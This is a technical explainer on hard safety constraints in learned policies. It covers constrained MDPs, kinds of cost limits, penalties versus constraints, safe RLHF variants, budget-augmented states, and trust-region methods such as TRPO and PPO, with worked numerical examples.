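# Hard safety constraints in learned policies: trust regions, safe parameter sets and the difficulty of optimising under them

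## Learned policies and the basics of constrained optimisation

In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is a function from what a system observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Engineers train a learned policy, usually a neural network, instead of writing its rules by hand. Robots, driving systems and language models all contain learned policies. Training raises a single score for doing the task well, and a policy can score highly while still occasionally doing something dangerous. Researchers have therefore sought ways to train and run policies under hard constraints, which are requirements that may not be broken for any gain in score. Their methods restrict the policy's actions, the changes from one version of the policy to the next, or its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a set that they regard as safe. The theory comes partly from reinforcement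 learning, the study of how a policy improves by trial and error, and partly from constrained optimisation, the study of how to find the best option that meets stated conditions.

### Policies and how training changes them

Suppose a small delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle and must stop at or before a line 13 metres ahead. Once a second, its controller reads the speed and the remaining distance and sets the brakes to a deceleration between 0 and 8 metres per second squared. The controller is the policy. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training changes, written together as θ.

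The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, pairs of speed and distance), a set of actions (the decelerations), the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ given the present state s and action a, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the vehicle got there. The reward is a number that the designers choose to express the task, perhaps one point per metre covered less a penalty for jolting the cargo. The policy's overall score is its expected return:

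J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 count for 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

To improve θ, the usual procedure is to estimate the direction in which J rises fastest and take a small step that way. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this direction, the policy gradient, has the form

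∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a in s and following the policy from then on, and d(s) weights each state by how often the vehicle meets it. A small step along the gradient shifts probability towards actions with a high Q. A change in θ also changes which states the vehicle reaches, but the formula contains no derivative of d, so engineers can estimate the gradient from recorded drives without working out that effect. Sutton and colleagues also proved convergence, but only to a locally optimal policy, and a much better one may exist elsewhere.

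Language models fit the same description. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as one score for the finished response.

### Maximising reward inside a feasible set

Designers could put the obstacle into the reward as a penalty, but a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh a penalty. Constrained optimisation keeps the two matters apart:

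maximise J(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0

The function g measures unsafe behaviour relative to a limit, for instance the distance by which the vehicle overshoots the line. The guarantee depends heavily on whether g stands for an average over many drives or for the worst of them. An MDP with such a condition on long-run totals is called a constrained MDP. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, require an expected total utility of at least b, which is the same problem with g equal to b minus that utility.

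The feasible set contains all the choices that satisfy the constraints. Suppose the vehicle's next braking command is 2, held for one second. The vehicle covers 9 metres and slows to 8 metres per second, and full braking then stops it in another 4 metres, right at the line. After any gentler command, the vehicle would cross the line even under full braking. The feasible commands therefore run from 2 to 8. They also form the safe action set of that state, meaning the actions after which the vehicle can still meet the constraint at all later times.

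A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The interval from 2 to 8 is convex. If the vehicle must shift at least 1 metre to either side to pass the obstacle, the set of safe shifts is non-convex, because shifts of −1 and +1 are both safe but their average, 0, causes a collision.

In their *Convex Optimization* lecture slides, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel use convexity to separate easy optimisation problems from hard ones. When the feasible set is convex and the objective is convex (for a minimisation) or concave (for a maximisation), reliable algorithms find the best feasible point without a starting guess or tuning. For non-convex problems, local methods can handle tasks as large as neural network training, but they find only a point that is best among nearby feasible points and don't show how far it falls short of the best overall. Global methods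 find the optimum, but the time they take can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Projection replaces a point outside a set with the nearest point inside it. A braking command of 0.5 becomes 2, and a command of 3 is unchanged. In the steering case, a shift of 0 is equally close to two safe points, −1 and +1, so the projection is not unique. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume a convex safe action set partly to guarantee uniqueness. They call the assumption mild because engineers commonly approximate the true safe set with a convex set inside it.

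A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is a penalty per unit of constraint violation. Instead of solving the constrained problem directly, one maximises J(θ) − λg(θ) and adjusts λ until the solution meets the limit. Suppose that braking at u reduces comfort by u², so that J = −u², and that safety requires u ≥ 2, so that g = 2 − u. With λ = 2 the best choice is u = 1, which is too gentle. With λ = 6 it is u = 3, which is harder than necessary, and with λ = 4 it is u = 2. This last value of λ is also the rate at which the best J improves as the limit is relaxed. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1.9 raises the best J from −4 to −3.61, or roughly 4 per unit. Boyd and colleagues derive this relationship for problems in which the penalty method recovers the constrained optimum and the optimal value varies smoothly with the limit.

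For constrained MDPs, Ding and colleagues assume the Slater condition, which requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with a margin to spare. The optimal multiplier λ is then at most the difference in reward between the best policy that satisfies the constraint and this policy, divided by the margin. In the braking example, u = 3 has a margin of 1 and scores −9 against the optimal −4, so the bound is 5, and the actual multiplier is 4.

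### Where a restriction can act

Engineers can restrict the policy's actions while the vehicle drives. The policy proposes a command, a filter projects it onto the interval from 2 to 8, and the brakes receive the result. The policy's weights can then take any values. But engineers have to know the safe action set in every state the vehicle enters, and they get it from a model of the vehicle. If wet brakes deliver at most 6 instead of 8, a vehicle that starts by braking at 2 runs about 1.3 metres past the line.

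During training, they can instead restrict the distance between the old policy and the new one. The common measure is the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q is

D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal. Suppose that in some state the old policy brakes hard with probability 0.5. The divergence from the old policy to a new one that brakes hard with probability 0.6 is 0.02, and to one with probability 0.9 it is 0.51. The order matters, since exchanging the old and new policies changes the 0.51 to 0.37. A limit of 0.1 on the divergence from the old policy allows the change to 0.6 but not to 0.9. The policies within the limit form a trust region.

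Qi and colleagues frame the problem as maximising an estimate of the improvement subject to a cap on the largest divergence in any state. Their main measure is total variation, the amount of probability that moves between actions, which is 0.4 for the change from 0.5 to 0.9. They use Pinsker's inequality to justify substituting the KL divergence, since the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence (here, 0.16 against 0.26). The cap is meant to keep learning stable and does not take the obstacle into account. New policies that brake hard with probability 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore equally close to the old one.

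The remaining option is to confine the parameters to a region where every setting gives a safe policy. Suppose the vehicle's controller is a tiny network that multiplies its sensor reading by a weight w₁ and the result by a weight w₂. For a reading of 1, the braking command is w₁w₂, which is safe between 2 and 8. If training keeps each weight between 1.5 and 2.5, the product stays between 2.25 and 6.25. This box of weights is a safe parameter set for that one reading, but a usable set must be safe for every reading that can occur. The box also excludes some safe settings, such as weights of 1 and 3, a loss called conservatism.

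### From weights to behaviour

The miniature controller brakes at 4 with weights of 2 and 2, and also with weights of −2 and −2. With the average of these weights, 0 and 0, the vehicle does not brake at all. The safety condition allows a single interval of braking values, which corresponds to two separate regions of weights with unsafe settings between them.

This happens because the network multiplies weights together. Boyd and colleagues state that if a map is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), the inputs it sends into a convex set also form a convex set. A controller whose braking is a single weighted sum of its readings therefore has a convex set of safe weights, since each state puts linear conditions on the weights and any number of linear conditions together still leave a convex set. A network with several layers is not affine in its weights. In the common design where each unit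 passes on its weighted input or zero, whichever is larger, the output adds up contributions from the active paths through the network, and each path multiplies one weight from every layer. Swapping two units in a layer, together with the weights attached to them, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Every safe setting of a large network's millions of weights therefore has an enormous number of equally safe copies, and the settings between them are not guaranteed to be safe.

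Trust regions present the same difficulty. An earlier edition of Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* slides lists relative entropy, or KL divergence, as a convex function. The probabilities that define policies within a given divergence of the old one therefore form a convex set, but the deep network weights that produce those probabilities need not.

Feedback over time can have this effect even without layers, because a controller repeatedly acts on states that its earlier actions produced. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) contains an example with two state variables, in which the rate of change of the state is a two-by-two matrix K of controller weights times the state. If the diagonal entries of K are −1 and the other two are a and b, the state settles to zero when ab is below 1 and runs away when ab is above 1. The system is therefore stable when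 (a, b) is (3, 0) or (0, 3), where the product is 0, but unstable at their average, (1.5, 1.5), where the product is 2.25. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, by Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), gives two linear controllers for three state variables, each with a finite long-run cost, whose average has an infinite one.

The expected reward J is no better behaved than the constraint, since it need not be concave in the policy's parameters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives an example in which a reward r arrives only after the right action in two successive states. The policy converts its parameters to probabilities by softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). One setting of the parameters gives the right action a probability of 3/4 in both states, so its expected reward is 9r/16. Another gives 1/4 in both,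 for an expected reward of r/16. The midpoint of the two settings gives 1/2 in both, for an expected reward of r/4, but if J were concave this would be at least the average of the other two, 5r/16.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that, if any policy is available, replacing the constraint with a penalty weighted by the right multiplier gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem. This is because a policy can be described by its occupation measure, which is how often the vehicle is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward and the expected value of the constrained quantity are weighted sums of the occupation measure, and the possible occupation measures form a convex set. If the policy must be expressed with a finite number of weights, a gap can open between the two optimal values, and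 its size depends on how well those weights can represent policies in general.

Training can succeed even when the problem is non-convex. Fazel and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the best linear controller from any stable starting point if the initial states are varied enough, because wherever the gradient is small, the cost is already close to its minimum. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024) covers a wider family of control problems with non-convex feasible sets, and plots one cost that is non-smooth along entire lines.

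For constrained MDPs, Ding and colleagues proved convergence to the global optimum for softmax policies with a separate parameter for each action in each state. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations. For more general smooth policies, their guarantee includes an additional error that depends on what the policy class can represent. Their bound on constraint violation applies to the average over all T iterations, so individual policies may break the limit.

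## What makes a constraint hard

A constraint is hard if no gain in reward can make up for breaking it, but this definition does not specify which cases the constraint covers. A limit may apply to the average episode (one complete run of the task, such as a delivery or an answer), to all but a few episodes, to every episode, or to every moment within an episode. A policy can meet one of these limits and badly break another.

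### Which cases a limit covers

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost c(s, a), which measures unsafe behaviour separately from reward, and a limit on that cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the limit. The table below sets out the main kinds of limit, including the anytime limit introduced in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024).

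In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, Cₜ is the running total c₀ + … + cₜ, and C is the total for the whole episode. B is a limit on totals, b is a limit on single steps, and δ is a tolerated probability. Many papers also discount later costs, as they do later rewards. The last column applies each limit to a made-up policy whose total cost is 0 in 99 of every 100 episodes and 100 in the other, with B = 1, b = 1 and δ = 1%.

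| Limit | Formula | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | E[C] ≤ B | Meets it |
| Chance | P(C > B) ≤ δ | Meets it |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ B) = 1 | Fails |
| Anytime | P(Cₜ ≤ B for every t) = 1 | Fails |
| Statewise | P(cₜ ≤ b for every t) = 1 | Depends on how the 100 builds up |

The policy goes over budget in 1% of its episodes, with a cost of 100 each time, so its average cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1, exactly the limit on expected cost. It fails the almost-sure limit, which requires every episode to stay within budget.

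The chance constraint counts violations without regard to their size, so the policy would still meet it if the bad episode cost a million instead of 100. The expected limit can miss frequent violations. If the policy cost 2 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest, its average would still be 1, but half its episodes would be over budget. Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst chosen fraction of episodes, reflects both the size and the frequency of violations. For the invented policy, the worst 1% of episodes average 100. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tested a limit on this quantity as an approximation to an almost-sure limit in simulated robot tasks, and a significant number of episodes still went over budget.

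When costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so an episode that ends within budget has stayed within budget throughout, and the almost-sure and anytime limits coincide. McMahan and Zhu use fuel as an example where the limits differ, with refuelling as a negative cost. Suppose a tank holds 50 litres and the vehicle burns 40, then burns 30, then takes on 40. The final total is 30, which is within the limit, but the running total reached 70, so the vehicle would have run out of fuel before refuelling.

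A statewise limit applies to each step separately. The invented policy's total cost of 100 breaks a per-step limit of 1 if it comes from a single collision, but not if it is spread evenly over 100 steps. Wachi and colleagues also include limits whose threshold changes from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a way to compute these costs by working backwards from the end of the episode. For the expected cost, the method multiplies the future cost from each possible next state by that state's probability and adds up the results. For the almost-sure cost, it takes the largest future cost among all next states with a probability above zero, so a next state with a probability of one in a billion matters as much as a likely one.

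Designers can sometimes enforce a chance constraint through an expected limit by choosing the cost carefully. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, every episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so the probability of a violation is at most the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues report that earlier researchers relied on this inequality because chance constraints are difficult to handle directly. However, the expected limit can be stricter than the chance constraint requires. A policy that spends 50 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 100 has a 1% probability of violation but an expected cost of 0.5, so an expected limit of 0.01 would exclude it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a limit on cumulative cost can imply a probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

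Even "with probability one" needs qualification. Most limits apply to the finished policy, but *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with limits that must also hold during training. The probabilities come from a model of the system, which can be wrong, as in the earlier wet-brakes example. Testing cannot establish probability one either, since even the invented policy has a 37% chance of completing 100 test episodes with no costly ones.

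### Penalties and constraints

Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward instead of imposing a limit, because ordinary training software can then maximise a single score. Three invented driving policies show what can go wrong. Each policy's reward and cost stay the same from episode to episode, and the limit on cost is 5.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score with penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
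| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 4 − 5λ |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10λ |

Of the three policies, the moderate one earns the most reward within the limit. But it doesn't score highest at any penalty weight, because it outscores the slow policy only if λ is below 0.8 and the fast policy only if λ is above 1.2. The fast policy, which breaks the limit, scores highest when λ is below 1, and above that the highest score goes to the slow policy, which earns no reward.

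Suppose the vehicle tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to drive slow or fast. Its average reward is 5 and its average cost is 5. An expected limit allows this mixture, which is better than the moderate policy. An almost-sure limit rules it out because half of its episodes have a cost of 10, so the moderate policy is then the best choice.

The zero-duality-gap theorem described earlier concerns the expected limit. With λ = 1, the highest value of reward − λ(cost − 5) is 5, which is the mixture's reward, so the penalty gives the right optimal value. But it doesn't identify the right policy, because the slow policy, the fast policy and every mixture of them have the same score at that weight. McMahan and Zhu proved that randomising has no advantage under anytime limits. Every action that a randomised policy might take must already be safe, so replacing each random choice with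 its best outcome doesn't reduce the reward.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that penalties with fixed weights are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. It gives a continuous version of the problem above, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is where sin x = ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x, which curves downwards across the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. x = π/2 breaks the limit, and x = 0 satisfies it with far more room than necessary. The same can happen with neural networks because they are non-convex, and checking whether it does would require solving the constrained problem first.

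Their other arguments apply even where a suitable weight exists. Finding it can take many training runs, because the weight sets how the penalty trades off against the main objective, while the designers want the constrained quantity at a particular level. In one of their examples, a network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and the search over penalty weights took seven runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that raising a stated limit weakens the requirement.

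Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard it is to tune a penalty weight on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They then adjusted the weight automatically during training, as with a Lagrange multiplier, and reached the target at 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the result is evidence that a fixed weight is hard to tune, but it doesn't show that every fixed weight would fail on this task.

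Penalties are simpler to use than constraints because a team can keep its usual software and optimiser, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable compromise. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, which have no natural threshold, but argue that an acceptable compromise is not the same as meeting a requirement. Constrained training has its own difficulties. On their cosine problem, the basic multiplier method does not converge without an added damping term, which also has to be tuned. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data, although the same is true of models trained with penalties.

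They exempt penalties on the violation alone from their criticism. If the score is reward − λ max(cost − 5, 0), the slow policy scores 0, the moderate policy 4 and the fast policy 10 − 5λ, so the moderate policy scores highest of the three for any λ above 1.2. The coin-toss mixture's score depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging the cost first leaves no excess over 5, so the mixture scores 5, more than the moderate policy. Measuring the excess in each episode and then averaging gives the mixture 5 − 2.5λ, which is less than the moderate policy's score. Designers of language models also have to choose between these two calculations.

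### Compensation between safe and harmful answers

Language models commonly learn to be helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adds a second learned model that scores harm, and imposes an expected limit on the harm score:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

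Here x is a prompt, y is a response, R is the helpfulness score and C is the harm score, which is above zero for a harmful response. The β term discourages the model from moving far from a reference model π_ref.

Since the cost C can be negative, very safe responses can compensate for harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one of its two responses is harmful. They also further trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit but nearly half of whose responses were unsafe. Training under the limit on expected cost did not make the model safer, because it already met that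 limit.

Limits on expected cost remain in use partly because they are mathematically convenient. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that expected cost is an affine function of the policy's probabilities, so the search over all policies reduces to a search for one number, the multiplier λ. For each λ, the best policy starts from the reference model and shifts probability towards responses whose reward is high after the penalty for harm is subtracted. The calculation does not limit the cost of any individual response.

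Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts the cost of every safe response as zero before averaging. It replaces the expected cost with

E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero, apart from cases with probability zero. Driving this average to zero therefore means making every response safe, and extra safety in some responses cannot offset violations in others. During training, RePO improves only helpfulness on responses that are already safe, and weighs helpfulness against harm on the rest. The penalty weight grows as violations accumulate and never falls.

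No policy can push the new quantity below zero, so none has the margin that the Slater condition requires. The earlier bound on the multiplier therefore no longer applies. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap the penalty weight, so a large enough gain in helpfulness could still outweigh a violation.

Their 2024 experiments used two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. After Safe RLHF training, the average costs were −12.50 and −6.92, well below the limit of 0, but 9% and 23% of the responses were still unsafe. RePO reduced these shares to 4% and 9%. Those figures come from the same cost model that guided the training. When GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set of prompts, it rated 72% and 69% of RePO's responses as safe, compared with 51% and 46% for Safe RLHF. Compensation was therefore part of the problem, but removing it from the formula still left many unsafe responses.

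Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only violations, but they average C before comparing it with the limit d. Their objective is the expected reward minus λ max(E[C] − d, 0). They prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit can be optimal only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty, and the extra reward cannot be larger than the range of rewards. (If rewards run from −R_max to R_max, that range is 2R_max, and by this reasoning λ has to be twice as large.) The theorem applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach, and in practice the team uses a moderate λ without calculating R_max.

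Pandit and colleagues say that their method enforces safety in expectation, not for each response. They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the single worst one. Their cost runs from 0 to 1, which limits how far low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones. If the average is at most 0.1, for example, no more than 20% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or higher. There would be no such bound if the cost could go far below zero.

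These limits apply to the measured cost, which may differ from the actual harm. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a refusal that describes social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". The Safe RLHF cost model scored it 0.70, which counts as unsafe, apparently because of the keywords, while their own model scored it 0.35. Their model matched human judgements about 92% of the time. A policy could meet an almost-sure limit on such a score and still give harmful answers in some of the cases where the score and human judgements differ.

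An almost-sure limit is also hard to impose on a language model because its softmax gives every token a probability above zero. If the model samples directly from those probabilities, every harmful response of finite length remains possible, however unlikely training has made it. Ruling out such responses completely requires restricting which tokens the model can choose as it writes.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

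Compensation also occurs between starting positions in control tasks. In Sootla and colleagues' 2022 simulations of a double pendulum, policies trained under a limit on expected cost kept the safety cost low from some starting positions and sacrificed safety for the task from others, while the average cost was within the limit. To remedy this, they made the remaining safety budget part of the state.

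Suppose costs are never negative and must total at most d over an episode. As with the anytime limit, the total stays within d only if every running total does, so one can check the budget at each step. Let zₜ be the budget left before step t. It starts at z₀ = d, and after each step

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

With γ = 1, this is subtraction. A budget of 10 followed by costs of 3, 4 and 5 leaves 7, then 3, then −2, so the episode goes over budget at the third step. With γ below 1, later costs count for less, and dividing by γ accounts for this by increasing the remaining budget.

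The new state is the pair (s, z). Its next value depends only on the current pair and the action, so the process is still Markov. The limit on the whole trajectory has become a condition on each state, z ≥ 0. Sootla and colleagues assign the ordinary task cost when z ≥ 0 and an infinite cost when z < 0. The result is an MDP without a separate constraint, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle. If a policy's expected cost in this new problem is finite, it must have zero probability of going over budget, because any positive probability of an infinite cost would make the expectation infinite.

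A policy needs the information in z. Suppose the budget is 10, the first leg of a delivery costs 2 or 8 with equal probability, and the vehicle can then take a shortcut that costs 5. A policy based only on the vehicle's location can never take the shortcut, because the total could reach 13. A policy that also uses the remaining budget can take it whenever the first leg cost 2. McMahan and Zhu proved that, under anytime limits, policies without this information can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

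In their own construction, McMahan and Zhu add the running total to the state and allow only actions that are certain not to take it over budget. This check is weaker than membership of the safe action set, because an action can pass it and still lead to a state where no action does. Similarly, the delivery vehicle can brake too gently and then be unable to stop before the line. The planner therefore has to look ahead over the whole episode to rule out such dead ends, and McMahan and Zhu showed that the planning problem is NP-hard in general.

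Computers also cannot train with infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues substitute a large number n, which turns the constraint back into a penalty. Suppose n is 200 and a shortcut on the last step saves 1 unit of task cost but exhausts the budget in one episode out of 1,000. The expected penalty is 0.2, which is less than the 1 unit saved, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Sootla and colleagues proved that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem as n grows. In their double-pendulum tests, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and above brought some of them back, which they attribute to numerical problems. All test episodes stayed within budget on a simpler pendulum task, but a few exceeded it on a more complex navigation task. The method does nothing to prevent violations during training.

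*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models without changing their weights. Its system, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a safety budget and deducts a cost as the text grows, which requires a cost model that can score unfinished text. For a language model, the text so far already determines how much of the budget remains, so tracking it in z adds no new information in principle, but it gives the search an explicit number to use.

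InferenceGuard generates several possible next blocks of tokens at a time and keeps the most promising. In one version, a small trained network called a critic uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the finished response will be within budget and how well it will do the task. If the critic's safety estimate is 0.5 or lower, the block gets a large penalty. Ji and colleagues extend the theorem from *Sauté RL* to this setting: if an optimal policy for the infinite-cost problem exists and has a finite cost, it is safe almost surely. They define "almost surely" as with a probability approaching one, which is looser than the usual meaning of exactly one. The theorem assumes an optimal policy, whereas the system relies on a finite penalty, a critic that can be wrong and a limited number of samples.

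With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, so about 9 in 100 exceeded a limit that, under the theorem, an optimal policy would never exceed. On Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, the figure was 100%. The test set contains 3,400 samples, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in 1,100. In the same tests, the methods that used a penalty multiplier had reasonable average costs, but all produced some responses over budget. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

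## Trust regions and how they are enforced

A trust region restricts how far an update may move a policy, mainly to keep training stable, whereas a cost limit restricts what the policy does. Trust regions can also limit danger, but only if the policy at the centre is already safe.

### Why updates stay close to the old policy

Before each update, engineers run the current policy and record what happens. The records show how good each action was in the states that this policy visits, but a changed policy visits different states. If the delivery vehicle learns to brake later, it will approach obstacles at speeds that rarely occur in the old records, so those records will be a poor guide to how well the new policy works.

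Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how close is close enough. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of an action, meaning the amount by which its expected return exceeds the old policy's average in that state. The new policy's expected return is exactly

J(new) = J(old) + Σₛ d_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a | s) A(s, a)

where d_new(s) weights each state by how often the new policy meets it. Nobody knows d_new before running the new policy, so the algorithm substitutes the old policy's weights. The result is an estimate, L(new), that has the same value and slope as J at the old policy. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises J. For larger steps, Schulman and colleagues proved that

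J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4γ A_max D² / (1 − γ)²

Here A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value, and D is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state.

The possible error scales with D² because one can sample the two policies' actions jointly so that they differ with probability at most D at each step. L correctly accounts for the first difference, so an error requires at least two in the same episode, and the chance of that is of order D². Halving a policy change therefore halves the possible gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter.

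The guarantee covers only tiny steps. L can exceed J(old) by at most 2D A_max / (1 − γ), and with γ = 0.99 this is larger than the penalty only if D is below about 0.005. The new policy could then move at most about half a percent of the action probability in any state. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that steps this small would be impractical, and replaced the penalty with a limit on step size that engineers choose.

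For language models, Qi and colleagues derived a similar bound without discounting. Its penalty is 2R_max T(T − 1)D² for responses of up to T tokens and rewards of at most R_max in size. By the same reasoning, this bound can guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(T − 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. They also give a version they describe as tighter for long responses, with a penalty of 4R_max times the expected sum of the total variations at each token. But the estimated gain can never exceed 2R_max times that sum, so this version limits how far performance can fall and cannot guarantee that it rises.

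### The TRPO step

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues built on this theory, maximises L subject to a limit δ on the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. The theory requires a limit in every state, but that would impose too many constraints to handle, so TRPO limits the average over the states that the old policy visits. A large change in a rare state may therefore have little effect on the average. Suppose the vehicle spends 1% of its time in a state where the probability of hard braking rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a divergence of 0.51 as before. If nothing else changes, the average is 0.005, half the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used.

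To find the best step, TRPO approximates L by a straight line and the average divergence by a quadratic. Writing Δ for the change in the weights, the problem becomes

maximise gᵀΔ subject to ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The vector g is the gradient of L, so gᵀΔ is the predicted gain. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average divergence at the old weights. There is no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. A Lagrange multiplier shows that the best Δ points along H⁻¹g, and the longest step that the limit allows is

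Δ = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g

Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions that barely affect behaviour and shortens it in directions that affect it strongly.

H has a row and a column for every weight. The network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games had 33,500 weights, so its H would have 1.1 billion entries. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. TRPO avoids building the matrix by solving Hx = g with the conjugate gradient method. *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization by Normalizing Flows Policy* (2018) explains that this method needs only products of H with individual vectors, which take relatively little computation. Schulman and colleagues found the extra computation small for their networks, but Qi and colleagues consider the method difficult to scale.

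The quadratic approximation is accurate only near the old weights. Suppose a policy with a single weight w brakes hard with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), currently 0.99, and the gradient points towards braking hard less often. With a divergence limit of δ = 0.01, the formula lowers w from 4.60 to 3.17 and the probability to 0.96. The actual divergence is 0.017, which is above the limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents the formula as giving only the initial step size. TRPO then calculates the actual divergence and shortens the step until it meets the limit. This is called a backtracking line search. In this example, halving the step reduces the divergence to 0.003.

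In the 2015 experiments, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk with TRPO. A version with a fixed penalty weight instead of the limit did well on the easier tasks, but its hopping and walking robots made no forward progress. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) added a limit on safety cost to the same kind of step.

### Ratio clipping in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, avoids H altogether, and its variants now dominate reinforcement learning for language models. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

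min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip moves r to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once r exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once r falls below 0.8.

PPO's clipping does not enforce a trust region, because the ratio r of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. When another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808 and PPO does not clip the update, although 19% of the total probability has moved. Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy, and PPO in effect estimates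 that average from a single sample.

Clipping also does not pull a ratio back once it has left the interval. That token's term then has zero gradient, and updates for other tokens, which share the same weights, can push the ratio further out. Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the KL divergence between successive policies in simulated robot tasks and found that it varied widely under PPO's core algorithm. It was steadier under the full version of PPO, mainly because that version gradually lowered the learning rate.

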